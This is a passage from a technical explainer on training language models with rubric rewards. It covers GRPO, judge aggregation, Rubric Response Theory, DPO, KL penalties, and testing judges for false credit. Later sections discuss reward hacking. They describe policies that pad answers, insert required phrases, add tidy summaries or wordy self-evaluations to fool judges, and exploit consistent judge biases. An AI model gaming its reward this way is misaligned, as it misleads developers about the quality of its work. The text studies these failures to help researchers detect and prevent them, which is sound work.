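where *ρ* is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, set *ε* to 0.2. Once a token in a well-rewarded response has become 20% more likely, the formula gives no reason to raise it further until the policy samples new responses. They also use a slightly different baseline, the average of the other responses in the group. In the example this multiplies every advantage by 4/3 and leaves the signs alone.

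### What the normalization removes

Because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, adding a constant to every reward in a group or multiplying them all by a positive number does not change the advantages. Raw totals of 7, 6, 6 and 3 points give the same advantages as 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3. Some developers give positive credit for avoiding a mistake instead of subtracting points for making it. An empty response to the five-criterion rubric then scores 5/15 instead of 0, but this shifts and rescales every reward in the same way, so the advantages within a group stay the same unless rewards are clipped.

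Putting tasks with different numbers of criteria on a common scale is still useful, for example when a developer subtracts a fixed penalty for excessive length. *PrismaCoder* (Sun, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to write code for charts and web pages, divides by the total weight to keep rewards comparable across such tasks. One verdict is then worth 0.25 in a rubric of four equal criteria and 0.05 in a rubric of twenty. But a common scale doesn't stop GRPO from treating a trivial difference like a large one. If half the responses to a prompt miss one minor criterion and are otherwise equal to the rest, their advantages are −1 and those of the rest are +1, however small the criterion's weight.

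A criterion has no effect on the policy update if every response in the group gets the same verdict on it. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, found that this happened for between 52.3% and 80.5% of criteria, depending on the dataset and the policy. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the policy learns nothing from that prompt. The PrismaCoder team therefore sampled five responses to each of 20,000 candidate prompts per domain and kept the 5,000 prompts whose scores varied most. Selecting for variation can also favor prompts on which the judge is inconsistent, so it works best with a judge whose verdicts are repeatable.

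### Separate verdicts or one overall rating

The formula above is explicit aggregation, in which the judge gives a verdict on each criterion and a fixed rule combines them. In holistic aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies both ways and, according to Yazdani and colleagues, considered fixed weights brittle. A holistic judge can treat one serious error as outweighing several minor strengths, while a weighted sum can do so only if someone foresaw the case and set the weights accordingly. But with holistic aggregation, the developer has no record of which criterion lowered the score.

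Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, make the verdict on each criterion stricter. They train a policy to write research plans and score each plan on ten criteria specific to the research goal. For each criterion, the judge checks the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, such as giving a specific solution or justifying the rationale, and lists any that it violates. The plan gets credit for the criterion only if the list is empty. In a test with a small policy, only checking whether the plan addressed each criterion lowered the final share of criteria satisfied from 29.7% to 19.8%. Keeping the guidelines but dropping the goal-specific criteria lowered it to 20.9%.

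With explicit aggregation, the judge can score each criterion in a separate call or all of them in one. Rao and Callison-Burch make a separate call for every criterion so that the judge's assessment of one quality doesn't influence its verdict on another. The calls add up quickly. Ye and colleagues trained on 32 prompts at a time, with four responses per prompt and about eleven criteria per response, or roughly 1,400 verdicts per step. Computing rewards took 70% to 80% of the time in each step, even though they gave the judge as many processors as training. Bhattarai and colleagues instead ask for all the criterion scores in one call. With 64 prompts and 32 responses each, they make 2,048 calls per step. Separate calls for their five to ten criteria would bring that to between 10,000 and 20,000. If the judge's output doesn't fit the required format, the response gets a score of zero.

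Bhattarai and colleagues also calculate how much averaging over criteria reduces random error. If each criterion's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, has independent error with variance τ², the error in the reward has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\mathrm{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

For weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, *M*_eff is 100/30, or about 3.3, so these four criteria reduce noise about as well as 3.3 equally weighted ones. This assumes independent errors, which is doubtful in practice. A judge that mistakes a confident tone for accuracy will probably err on several criteria at once, and scoring them all in one call may make this worse. Bhattarai and colleagues note that averaging doesn't remove errors of this kind.

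### An external judge or a copy of the policy

Gunjal and colleagues, who used an external judge, report that rubrics improved the alignment of smaller judges and reduced the variation in performance between judges of different sizes, which makes a small judge more practical. Goel and colleagues used a frozen copy of the policy from before training as the judge. The policy can learn from a judge no more capable than itself because the judge sees the rubric and a reference solution, which make checking a plan easier than writing one without them. Even so, Goel and colleagues found that the models small enough for them to run themselves were too lenient as judges, so they instructed the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before scoring it.

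The judge can also change along with the policy. Ye and colleagues compared a frozen Qwen3-32B judge with one that always used the policy's current parameters. They trained on the 4,000 easier HealthBench conversations and tested on the 1,000 hardest, with GPT-4.1 grading the results. The policy scored 0.147 before training, 0.446 with the frozen judge and 0.486 with itself as judge. Making the self-judge's output more random raised the score to 0.500. Self-judging also shortened each training step by up to 30%. Its success depended on the policy continuing to judge well during training, and Ye and colleagues confirmed that it did by comparing its verdicts with physicians'. However, rewards from different training steps aren't directly comparable, since a rise could come from better responses or a more generous judge.

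### With or without a KL penalty

Bhattarai and colleagues keep the KL penalty and set β to 0.01. They estimate it for each token as

$$e^{u} - 1 - u, \qquad u = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi}$$

Unlike the simple log ratio, this estimate is never negative. The penalty is about 0.19β for a token twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model, and about 0.31β for one half as likely. The objective combines the penalty with normalized advantages, not raw rewards, so its strength relative to a reward difference of 0.1 depends on how much rewards vary in the rest of the group.

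Goel and colleagues and Ye and colleagues leave the penalty out. Goel and colleagues tested this on a small policy, Qwen3-4B, using Claude Sonnet 4 as a stronger judge that they hadn't trained against. After training, the version without the penalty satisfied 29.7% of criteria and the version with it 23.3%. They also read some of the plans and noticed no reward hacking. The result is a reasonable argument for dropping the penalty in short runs, but both versions trained for 200 steps, so the penalized policy may only have learned more slowly. Claude also graded with the same kind of rubric, so its scores would be better at revealing the training judge's mistakes than at measuring qualities the rubrics left out.

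### Rubric Response Theory

In the worked example, a weighted sum gives responses B and C the same score, 0.6, even though they meet different sets of criteria. B meets the criteria with weights 4 and 2, and C meets those with weights 3, 2 and 1. Yazdani and colleagues propose Rubric Response Theory (RRT), which borrows from the statistics of exams. An examiner learns more about a student from some questions than from others, and RRT applies the same idea to criteria.

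Each criterion has a difficulty *b_j* and a discrimination *a_j*, which measures how sharply it separates good responses from bad ones. A response of quality *z* passes the criterion with probability

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The reward is the value of *z* that best explains all the verdicts together, given a prior belief that quality is normally distributed around zero.

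Suppose the weight-4 criterion is easy (*b* = −1), the weight-3 and weight-2 criteria are average (*b* = 0), and the weight-1 criterion is hard (*b* = 1). Suppose also that every discrimination and the prior variance are 1. An average response then passes the easy criterion 84% of the time and the hard one 16% of the time. The most probable quality is 0 for both A and B, about 0.42 for C and −0.55 for D. C scores highest because it met three criteria, including the hard one.

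C also failed the criterion the rubric's author considered most important. RRT doesn't use the assigned weights, because it treats a verdict as evidence of overall quality, however much the author cares about that criterion. That is a serious drawback if the weight-4 criterion concerns a dangerous dose. RRT also assumes that every criterion reflects one underlying quality, so it suits a rubric for scientific accuracy better than one that trades completeness against brevity.

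A small network predicts each criterion's difficulty and discrimination from the text of the prompt and the criterion, so RRT can handle new rubrics. At every training step, RRT first estimates the quality of the new responses with these parameters held fixed, then adjusts the network to fit the new verdicts. The parameters therefore change as the policy improves and criteria that were once difficult become easy.

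Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four sets of prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Policies trained with RRT satisfied 1.7 percentage points more criteria on average than policies trained with GRPO on assigned weights. RRT also had the higher weighted score, 75.5% to 73.8%, even though it ignores the weights. The advantage disappeared on the other two policies, with RRT 0.2 points lower on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points higher on Llama-3.1-8B. With one training run per condition, differences of this size could be due to chance.

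RRT's savings on judging may turn out to be more useful than its scores. A criterion that nearly every response passes says little about their quality. The model measures this with Fisher information, the amount a verdict is expected to reveal:

$$I_j(z) = a_j^2\,\frac{\phi(u)^2}{P_j(1-P_j)}, \qquad u = a_j(z-b_j)$$

where φ is the normal density. With discrimination 1, a criterion that a response has an even chance of passing carries about five times as much information as one it has a 98% chance of passing. The program judges the most informative criterion first, updates its estimates of quality, and chooses the next. With half the criteria judged, the average scores stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging. On the medical and science prompts, this cut judge requests by 49% and the time per step by 24% to 29%.

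In *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also object to adding up verdicts, but their reason is that progress on a weak skill can disappear in the total. They standardize each criterion's scores within the group before combining them. In the worked example only C meets the weight-1 criterion, so C would get +1.73 for it and the others −0.58 each. This gives more influence to a rare success, but also to a rare false credit.

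### Direct preference optimization with a rubric judge

The scorer doesn't have to supply a reward during training. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it only decides which of two existing responses is better, and the policy learns from the labeled pairs. DPO starts from the formula for the optimal policy given earlier, which can be rearranged to express the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when comparing two responses to the same prompt. The training loss for a preferred response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻ is therefore

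$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Minimizing the loss makes the preferred response relatively more likely than the rejected one.

In the worked example, A beats B by 0.1 and D by 0.4, but DPO records both only as wins. The false credit would turn D's losses to B and C into wins but leave A's win over B unchanged, whereas in GRPO it also reversed B's update relative to the group. More importantly, the pairs are usually complete before training begins. The policy can learn the judge's mistakes from them, but it can't find more by trying new responses, and it gets no feedback on the new responses it starts to write.

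Anugraha and colleagues used R3 to label HelpSteer3 pairs and trained Llama 3.2 3B on them with DPO. They tested the policy on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, and MT-Bench, a general test of conversation. GPT-4.1 mini graded the responses on both. They also ran GRPO, using R3 to rate each response separately.

| Training | R3 judge | WildBench before | WildBench after | MT-Bench after (5.75 before) |
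|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8B | 15.70 | 21.67 | 6.13 |
| DPO | 14B | 15.70 | 23.45 | 6.20 |
| GRPO, 4 responses per prompt | 8B | 12.66 | 18.72 | 5.66 |
| GRPO, 16 responses per prompt | 8B | 12.66 | 22.68 | 6.07 |
| GRPO, 8 responses per prompt | 14B | 12.66 | 19.32 | 5.78 |
| GRPO, 16 responses per prompt | 14B | 12.66 | 18.65 | 5.87 |

Anugraha and colleagues conclude that DPO generally gave better and more stable results, and they suspect that R3's separate ratings are too poorly calibrated for GRPO. The MT-Bench scores support their conclusion. The WildBench scores are harder to interpret because the same untrained policy scored 15.70 in one set of experiments and 12.66 in the other. Relative to each method's own starting score, GRPO with the 8B judge and 16 responses gained 10 points, while DPO with the same judge gained 6. DPO was much faster, taking about 4 hours on four H100 processors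 compared with 88 for GRPO with 16 responses. REINFORCE++, an on-policy method that doesn't use GRPO's group comparison, took about 4.6 hours and barely improved the policy.

R3's quality as a judge explains only part of the DPO gain. Labels from RM-R1 still raised the WildBench score to between 20.42 and 22.28, and labels from another team's 49-billion-parameter judge raised it to 23.30. The comparison doesn't include a policy trained on the dataset's original human labels, so it isn't clear how much R3's labels improved on them.

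### What training achieved

The small run by Rao and Callison-Burch shows that the procedure can be inexpensive. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 320 prompts with complicated instructions, each paired with around seven expert-written criteria, and used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. Judging cost about $12 for 50 steps, or roughly 95,000 verdicts if the judge checked every criterion. On 81 other prompts, the average score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect responses rose from 21 to 30. Responses also became a third shorter, so the gain didn't come from longer answers.

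The run is weak evidence that rubric training improved the policy, because Rao and Callison-Burch used the same 81 prompts to choose the best of ten checkpoints and to measure the improvement. When they generated new responses and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them, the gain shrank to 0.023, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The policy also improved slightly on IFEval, where software checks whether a response follows instructions, but that gain wasn't significant either. The run is still good evidence that rubric training is affordable.

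Bhattarai and colleagues tested their policy on questions with known answers, as Gunjal and colleagues did with GPQA-Diamond. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on questions from scientific documents and showed the documents only to the judge. The policy improved on two mathematics benchmarks and two versions of GPQA.

Goel and colleagues provide the most direct evidence from people. They took research goals and rubrics from published papers and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time. They limited each plan to 750 words because longer plans have more chances to meet a criterion, but they let the policy reason at any length beforehand. The reward was the fraction of criteria satisfied, minus 1 if the plan broke the limit. A plan that met every criterion in 751 words would get 0, the same as a plan within the limit that met none.

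Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared plans from before and after training for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal. They preferred the trained policy's plans in 70% of comparisons and rated them 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the plans from before training. All three experts preferred the trained policy's plan for 31 goals and the earlier plan for two. Scores from a panel of three leading models also showed relative improvements of 10% to 15% in machine learning, medicine and recent preprints, although the paper's abstract gives 12% to 22%. The policy trained on medical papers improved by 15% on machine-learning goals, so it had learned something about planning that wasn't specific to medicine.

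Imitating good answers worked much worse in these experiments. When Goel and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-4B policy to reproduce the reference plans, the share of criteria it satisfied fell from 12.0% to 3.4%. Those plans were vague summaries, so better examples might have done less harm. Ye and colleagues saw a similar drop after training on HealthBench's ideal answers.

The experts usually preferred the trained policy's plans for meeting the stated requirements (77.1% of comparisons) and for soundness (72.5%), but they usually preferred the original policy's plans for clarity and feasibility, where the trained policy won only 43.7% and 36.4% of comparisons. The judge had guidelines on detail and cost, but Goel and colleagues suspect that it applied the cost guideline poorly.

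## Why optimizing against a fixed scorer can lower quality

Goel and colleagues trained a policy to write research plans. It got better at meeting the requirements in its rubrics but worse at clarity and feasibility, though experts still preferred its plans overall. With more training, responses can get worse overall while the training reward keeps rising. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Researchers first measured the effect carefully on preference-trained reward models, and most of the explanation also applies to rubrics.

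### The rise, peak and fall of quality

Finding the point where quality starts to fall requires measuring quality many times during training, which is too expensive with human raters. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the true quality of a response. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of the labels to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then train a policy against a proxy and use the gold model to check cheaply whether the policy's responses were improving.

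They optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters in two ways, by reinforcement learning with PPO and no KL penalty, and by best-of-*n* sampling, in which the policy writes *n* responses and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Best-of-*n* doesn't change the policy's parameters, but it shifts the output distribution by a KL divergence of log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. For *n* = 1,000, this is about 5.9 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms.

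With both methods the gold score rose, reached a peak and then fell as the proxy score went on rising. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the initial policy's gold score is 0, the following curves fit the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here α reflects the gain from early optimization and β the rate at which the proxy's errors reduce it. (This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient, and each method has its own α and β.) The formulas imply that with best-of-*n*, the gold score returns to its starting value when the KL divergence is four times what it was when the gold score peaked. With reinforcement learning, this happens at about 7.4 times. Beyond that point, the policy is worse than it was before training.

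Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, then tested it with *n* up to 60,000 and found that it still fit. There is less reason to treat the reinforcement learning formula as a law. It implies an infinitely steep rise at the start of training, and they chose it because the alternatives they tried fit or extrapolated worse.

The smooth curves are averages, and results for individual prompts are much messier. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest out of 10 was a sponge, with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The highest-scoring of 100 was a garbled sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The highest-scoring of 30,000 was about a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than the sponge's. So the gold model also makes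 mistakes, and the experiment doesn't measure any harm from optimizing toward them.

Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed around zero. The expected gold score of a response with proxy score *c* is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold}\mid \text{proxy}=c] = c\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

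If the two variances are equal, a response with a proxy score of 2 has an expected gold score of 1. The proxy overstates the improvement, but responses with higher proxy scores are still better on average, however high the scores go.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the policy writing responses unlike those in the proxy's training data. The proxy is still as accurate on the old responses, but the policy no longer writes them. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

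Refitting the proxy to the policy's new responses should therefore help. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing a run into *k* equal stages, with a new proxy for each, would raise the final gold score by β*d* log *k*. They assume that α and β stay the same after each refit and that the distances from each stage can be summed. They didn't test the prediction, but it agrees with an earlier result on summaries from Ziegler and colleagues, whose labelers preferred the policy trained with a regularly refitted reward model.

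In the experiments, larger proxy reward models and more training data both reduced over-optimization. Policy size had little effect. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at nearly the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. But these were GPT-3 models, and Gao and colleagues warn that the curves may not hold for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model. Policies have become far more capable since 2022, so the shape of the curves is more likely to carry over than any particular coefficient.

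### Errors among the best responses

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show mathematically in *Chasing the Tail* that, under certain assumptions, a scorer's errors about the best responses do the most harm. They treat the proxy reward as a function of the gold reward and study the policy that exactly maximizes the KL-penalized objective.

Their theorem assumes that, for each prompt, the gold rewards of the original policy's responses are uniform between 0 and 1, and so are the proxy rewards. A gold reward therefore works like a percentile. A response with a gold reward of 0.8 is better than 80% of the original policy's responses to that prompt, and the average gold reward after training equals the win rate against the original policy. Because the proxy rewards are also uniform, a faulty proxy can rank responses in the wrong order, but it can't bunch its scores together or spread them out.

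The trained policy's expected gold reward is then

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,w(u)\,du, \qquad w(u) = \frac{e^{u/\beta}}{\beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)}$$

where *u* is a proxy score, *q*(*u*) is the true quality of a response with that score, and β is again the strength of the KL penalty. The factor *w*(*u*) is the weight that training gives to responses with that score, and it grows exponentially as the score rises. At β = 0.2, a response with a proxy score of 1 gets about 12 times the weight of one with a score of 0.5, and about 148 times the weight of one with a score of 0. So a mistake about the quality of a top-scoring response counts for far more than the same mistake further down.

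The table applies the formula to three proxies. One is correct, one reverses the order of the worse half of the responses, and one reverses the order of the better half. Before training, the expected gold reward is 0.5.

| β | KL divergence | Correct proxy | Worse half reversed | Better half reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.55 |

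Reversing the proxy's ranking within the worse half lowers the expected gold reward slightly at first and hardly at all by the end, because the trained policy has stopped giving those responses. With the ranking reversed within the better half instead, the expected gold reward rises and then falls, because training has two opposite effects. It moves the policy from the worse half to the better half, which the proxy still ranks higher. The share of responses from the better half rises from 50% before training to 73%, 92% and nearly 100% as β decreases. But within the better half, training favors lower-quality responses, and the average quality there drops from 0.75 to 0.71, 0.66 and 0.55. Once almost every response comes from the better half, the first effect can add little more, but the second continues to lower quality. The expected gold reward peaks at a β of about 0.22. As β approaches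 zero, the policy gives only the response with the highest proxy score, which is really the median response, so the expected gold reward returns to 0.5.

A developer couldn't detect this from the training reward. At each value of β, all three proxies give the same average proxy score (0.66, 0.81 and 0.95 for the three values). The KL divergence is also the same across proxies, because under these assumptions it depends only on β.

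In this model, final quality depends on which response the proxy ranks highest, so small errors near the top may not do serious harm. If the proxy reverses only the best tenth of the responses, the expected gold reward is still 0.92 at β = 0.05 and never falls below 0.9 after that. Zhang and colleagues find that ranking the best 10% correctly is enough to bring the win rate close to the optimum at a moderate KL divergence, even if the proxy ranks the rest incorrectly.

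The assumptions leave out several features of real rubrics. The proxy score is a function of true quality, so two equally good responses must get the same score. This excludes tricks, such as a confident closing sentence, that raise the score of some responses but not others of the same quality. The theorem also rules out ties, which are common with rubrics, since four equally weighted yes-or-no criteria allow only five scores. Ties do less damage than reversals. If the proxy gave every response in the better half the same top score, the expected gold reward would level off at 0.75 instead of falling. Real training only approximates the optimal policy, so the numbers in the table show the direction of the errors' effect, not the results of a particular run.

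### What reuse adds

The theorem treats every prompt separately, but a policy uses the same parameters for all of them, so a behavior it learns on one prompt can spread to others. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this to make two arguments about why rubrics are easy to exploit.

Quality can fall partly because the same criteria often recur across prompts. If "well-organized" is a criterion for every prompt, a policy can meet it by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the rest contains. Training on every prompt then reinforces the same habit.

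Optimizing against a fixed judge can lower quality even when each prompt has its own rubric, because the judge can repeat its mistakes from one rubric to the next. Mahmoud and colleagues found that both a weak and a strong judge gave undeserved credit in the same few ways, in medicine and in science.

Yang and colleagues also argue that a criterion that stays the same throughout training is a stable target. Once the policy finds an easy way to pass it, every later step rewards the same shortcut. GRPO limits this to some extent, because once every answer has a bulleted summary, the "well-organized" criterion affects the update only when a response lacks one. Other shortcuts have no natural limit. If longer answers cover more criteria, the policy can keep gaining by making them longer.

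The evidence for these arguments is uneven. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added known biases to a judge and reliably reproduced reward hacking, so a policy can discover and exploit a consistent error in the judge. To find out how much worse an error becomes when it affects every prompt, researchers would also have to train a policy with a judge that makes the same error on only a few prompts. Yang and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

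Yang and colleagues tested the effect of changing the target. At each training step they left a random selection of criteria out of the reward, so the policy couldn't count on any one criterion. Late in training, a stronger judge scored Qwen3-8B 2 points higher on medical questions and 7 points higher on scientific ones when about half the criteria were left out than when the full rubric was used, as the stable-target argument predicts. However, leaving out criteria also adds noise to the updates, which could help for other reasons, and Yang and colleagues call their explanation an intuition. Almost all their results come from single training runs.

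However, a reused scorer can be checked much more thoroughly. A developer who uses one scorer in ten projects can spend ten times as much on checking it for the same cost per project, and can fix a weakness found in one run before the next. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which policies added artifacts and wordy self-evaluations to fool the judge, and the researchers proposed criteria that penalize this. Such criteria are useful for almost any task, whereas a correction to the bicarbonate rubric helps with only one question.

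The same kinds of false credit keep recurring, which is a reason to expect old checks to help on new tasks. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Mahmoud and colleagues tried to test this directly by training policies on a new task with and without the fixes from earlier tasks, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured. Even with fixes between runs, the policy still trains against a fixed scorer during each run.

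### Whether rubrics resist over-optimization

If errors in scoring the best responses do the most harm, a scorer's developer needs examples of excellent responses, which the policy rarely produces. A stronger model can supply them, but its responses also differ in style, and a preference-trained reward model may learn to reward that style. A rubric can avoid this with criteria such as whether the response recommends an urgent brain scan, which doesn't depend on who wrote the response or how they formatted it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that rubrics can use examples from stronger models without picking up their irrelevant features.

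One experiment tested the problem with preference-trained reward models on medical questions. GPT-4.1 chose the better response in each pair, and its choices were used to train a reward model based on Llama-3.1-8B. One copy of Qwen3-8B-Base was then trained against this reward model with GRPO. For comparison, another copy was trained with rubrics that GPT-4.1 had written from the prompts alone. Win rates were measured against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 choosing the winner.

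| Source of the reward | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on the policy's own responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Reward model trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses | 22.4% | 0.280 |
| Reward model trained on both | 30.7% | 0.303 |
| Rubrics written from the prompts alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |

Training the reward model only on the stronger model's responses made it less useful. Training it on both kinds of responses raised the win rate but not the HealthBench score. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the reward model had learned superficial features that raise a language-model judge's ratings, which is a reasonable reading, though they didn't examine the features directly. Their reward models were also trained on only 5,000 to 10,000 pairs. They acknowledge that other teams have successfully trained preference models on stronger models' responses with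 far more data, up to 20 million examples.

The last row is evidence against the view that rubrics are inherently more robust. Rubrics written from the prompts alone gave a lower win rate than the reward model trained on the policy's own responses, and about the same HealthBench score. Policies trained on these rubrics also peaked early and then declined with longer training. The policy did better than all the others, with a win rate of 34.4% and a HealthBench score of 0.351, only after Zhang and colleagues refined the rubrics using several strong and varied responses. The benefit therefore seems to depend on what the criteria contain, not just on having them written down. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, so its scores may favor policies trained on rubrics.

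Rubrics often include criteria about style. Yang and colleagues print a rubric from their medical training data for a question about the age at which children usually get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires each of two names for the condition to appear at least twice. A policy can meet both by inserting the right words, which makes the answer worse for a reader who only wanted the age range. Even when a criterion is about substance, a judge may score a polished answer more generously.

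### What a KL penalty can and can't do

In the worked example, a stronger KL penalty limits the damage from a bad scorer. With the better half reversed, the expected gold reward is 0.63 at β = 0.2 and 0.55 at β = 0.05. But with a correct scorer, β = 0.2 gives 0.81 when the policy could have reached 0.95. To set the penalty well, a developer needs to know how accurate the scorer is on the best responses, and neither the training reward nor the KL divergence shows this.

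Gao and colleagues varied the penalty for moving away from the starting policy and found that it worked much like stopping training early. The penalty limited how far the policy moved, but at any given distance, a penalized policy's gold score was no higher than an unpenalized one's. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result with a language-model judge. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge based on Qwen3-14B that gave scores without reasoning first. They tried penalties of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, as well as no penalty. According to a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the policies showed similar reward hacking in every case. A large enough penalty would prevent reward hacking by keeping the policy from changing, but it would also keep the policy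 from learning anything useful.

In theory, a KL penalty can also fail completely. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers reward models whose errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Suppose the original policy gives a certain worthless response once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 1,000. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before has a KL divergence from the original of only about 0.08, yet its average reward rises by about 10. With heavy enough tails, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily little KL divergence, even if its responses don't improve at all.

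Rubric scores between 0 and 1 rule this out. In the same example, giving the worthless response 1% of the time can raise the average reward by at most 0.01. Kwa and colleagues list bounded rewards among the ways to prevent the catastrophic case. They also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality grows without limit as the penalty weakens. That guarantee doesn't apply to rubrics, because their scores have a maximum and their errors are unlikely to be independent of quality. A shortcut such as padding an answer changes both the score and the answer's quality.

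Reward hacking can still occur when rewards are bounded, as the proxy with its better half reversed shows, and the penalty can stop preventing it quite suddenly as the coefficient β falls. Suppose a trick found in one in a million of the reference model's responses scores 1, and every other response scores 0.5. By the formula for the optimal policy, the trick appears in about 2% of responses at β = 0.05 and in 99.8% at β = 0.025. These values don't apply directly to GRPO, which rescales the rewards before combining them with the penalty, but they show why a setting that prevented a shortcut in one run may fail after a small change.

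Developers of large models disagree about whether to keep the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 were trained without one, while Moonshot used one for Kimi K2. In the paper's experiments on human-feedback rewards and mathematics, penalizing large gradients worked better than either choice.

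## Testing the judge and rubric before training

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can exploit a scorer's errors, but it doesn't identify them. Before training, a developer can find many of these errors using the starting policy, the scorer and a reference judge, meaning a stronger judge or panel that plays no part in training. These tests take little compute compared with the training runs they can save. Each of the main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues took about a day and a half on 16 H100 processors.

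### Comparing verdicts criterion by criterion

The developer tests the judge first because a faulty judge distorts every later test. The developer samples responses from the policy and has both the judge and the reference mark every criterion. False credit is counted separately from missed credit, where the judge fails a criterion that the response meets. Mahmoud and colleagues did this before choosing their training judges. Their policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 1,000 medical and 1,000 science prompts, and they compared each candidate judge's verdicts with the majority verdicts of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

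| Judge | Medical: agreement | Medical: false credit | Medical: missed credit | Science: agreement | Science: false credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92.6% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 93.0% | 4.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.0% | 7.7% | 1.4% | 90.4% | 8.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 5.0% | 4.5% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% | 19.8% |
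| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 37.1% | 1.0% | 67.5% | 31.0% |

These percentages are shares of all verdicts, but a judge can give false credit only on criteria that the response fails, so they make false credit look rarer than it is. If the panel rejects 70 of every 100 criteria, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passes 10.3 of those 70 in medicine, or 15%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly passes 53%. Of all the credit GPT-4o-mini gives, 31% is false, compared with 15% for GPT-OSS-120B.

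False credit matters more than average agreement because training spreads it. When the judge credits a point that a response doesn't make, the policy becomes more likely to write whatever misled the judge, so the same error appears in more responses at the next step. Missed credit may train a good behavior out of the policy, but it also makes the responses that the judge misreads rarer. A developer who chose a medical judge by agreement alone would pick GPT-5-mini over GPT-OSS-20B, even though GPT-5-mini gives false credit about one and a half times as often.

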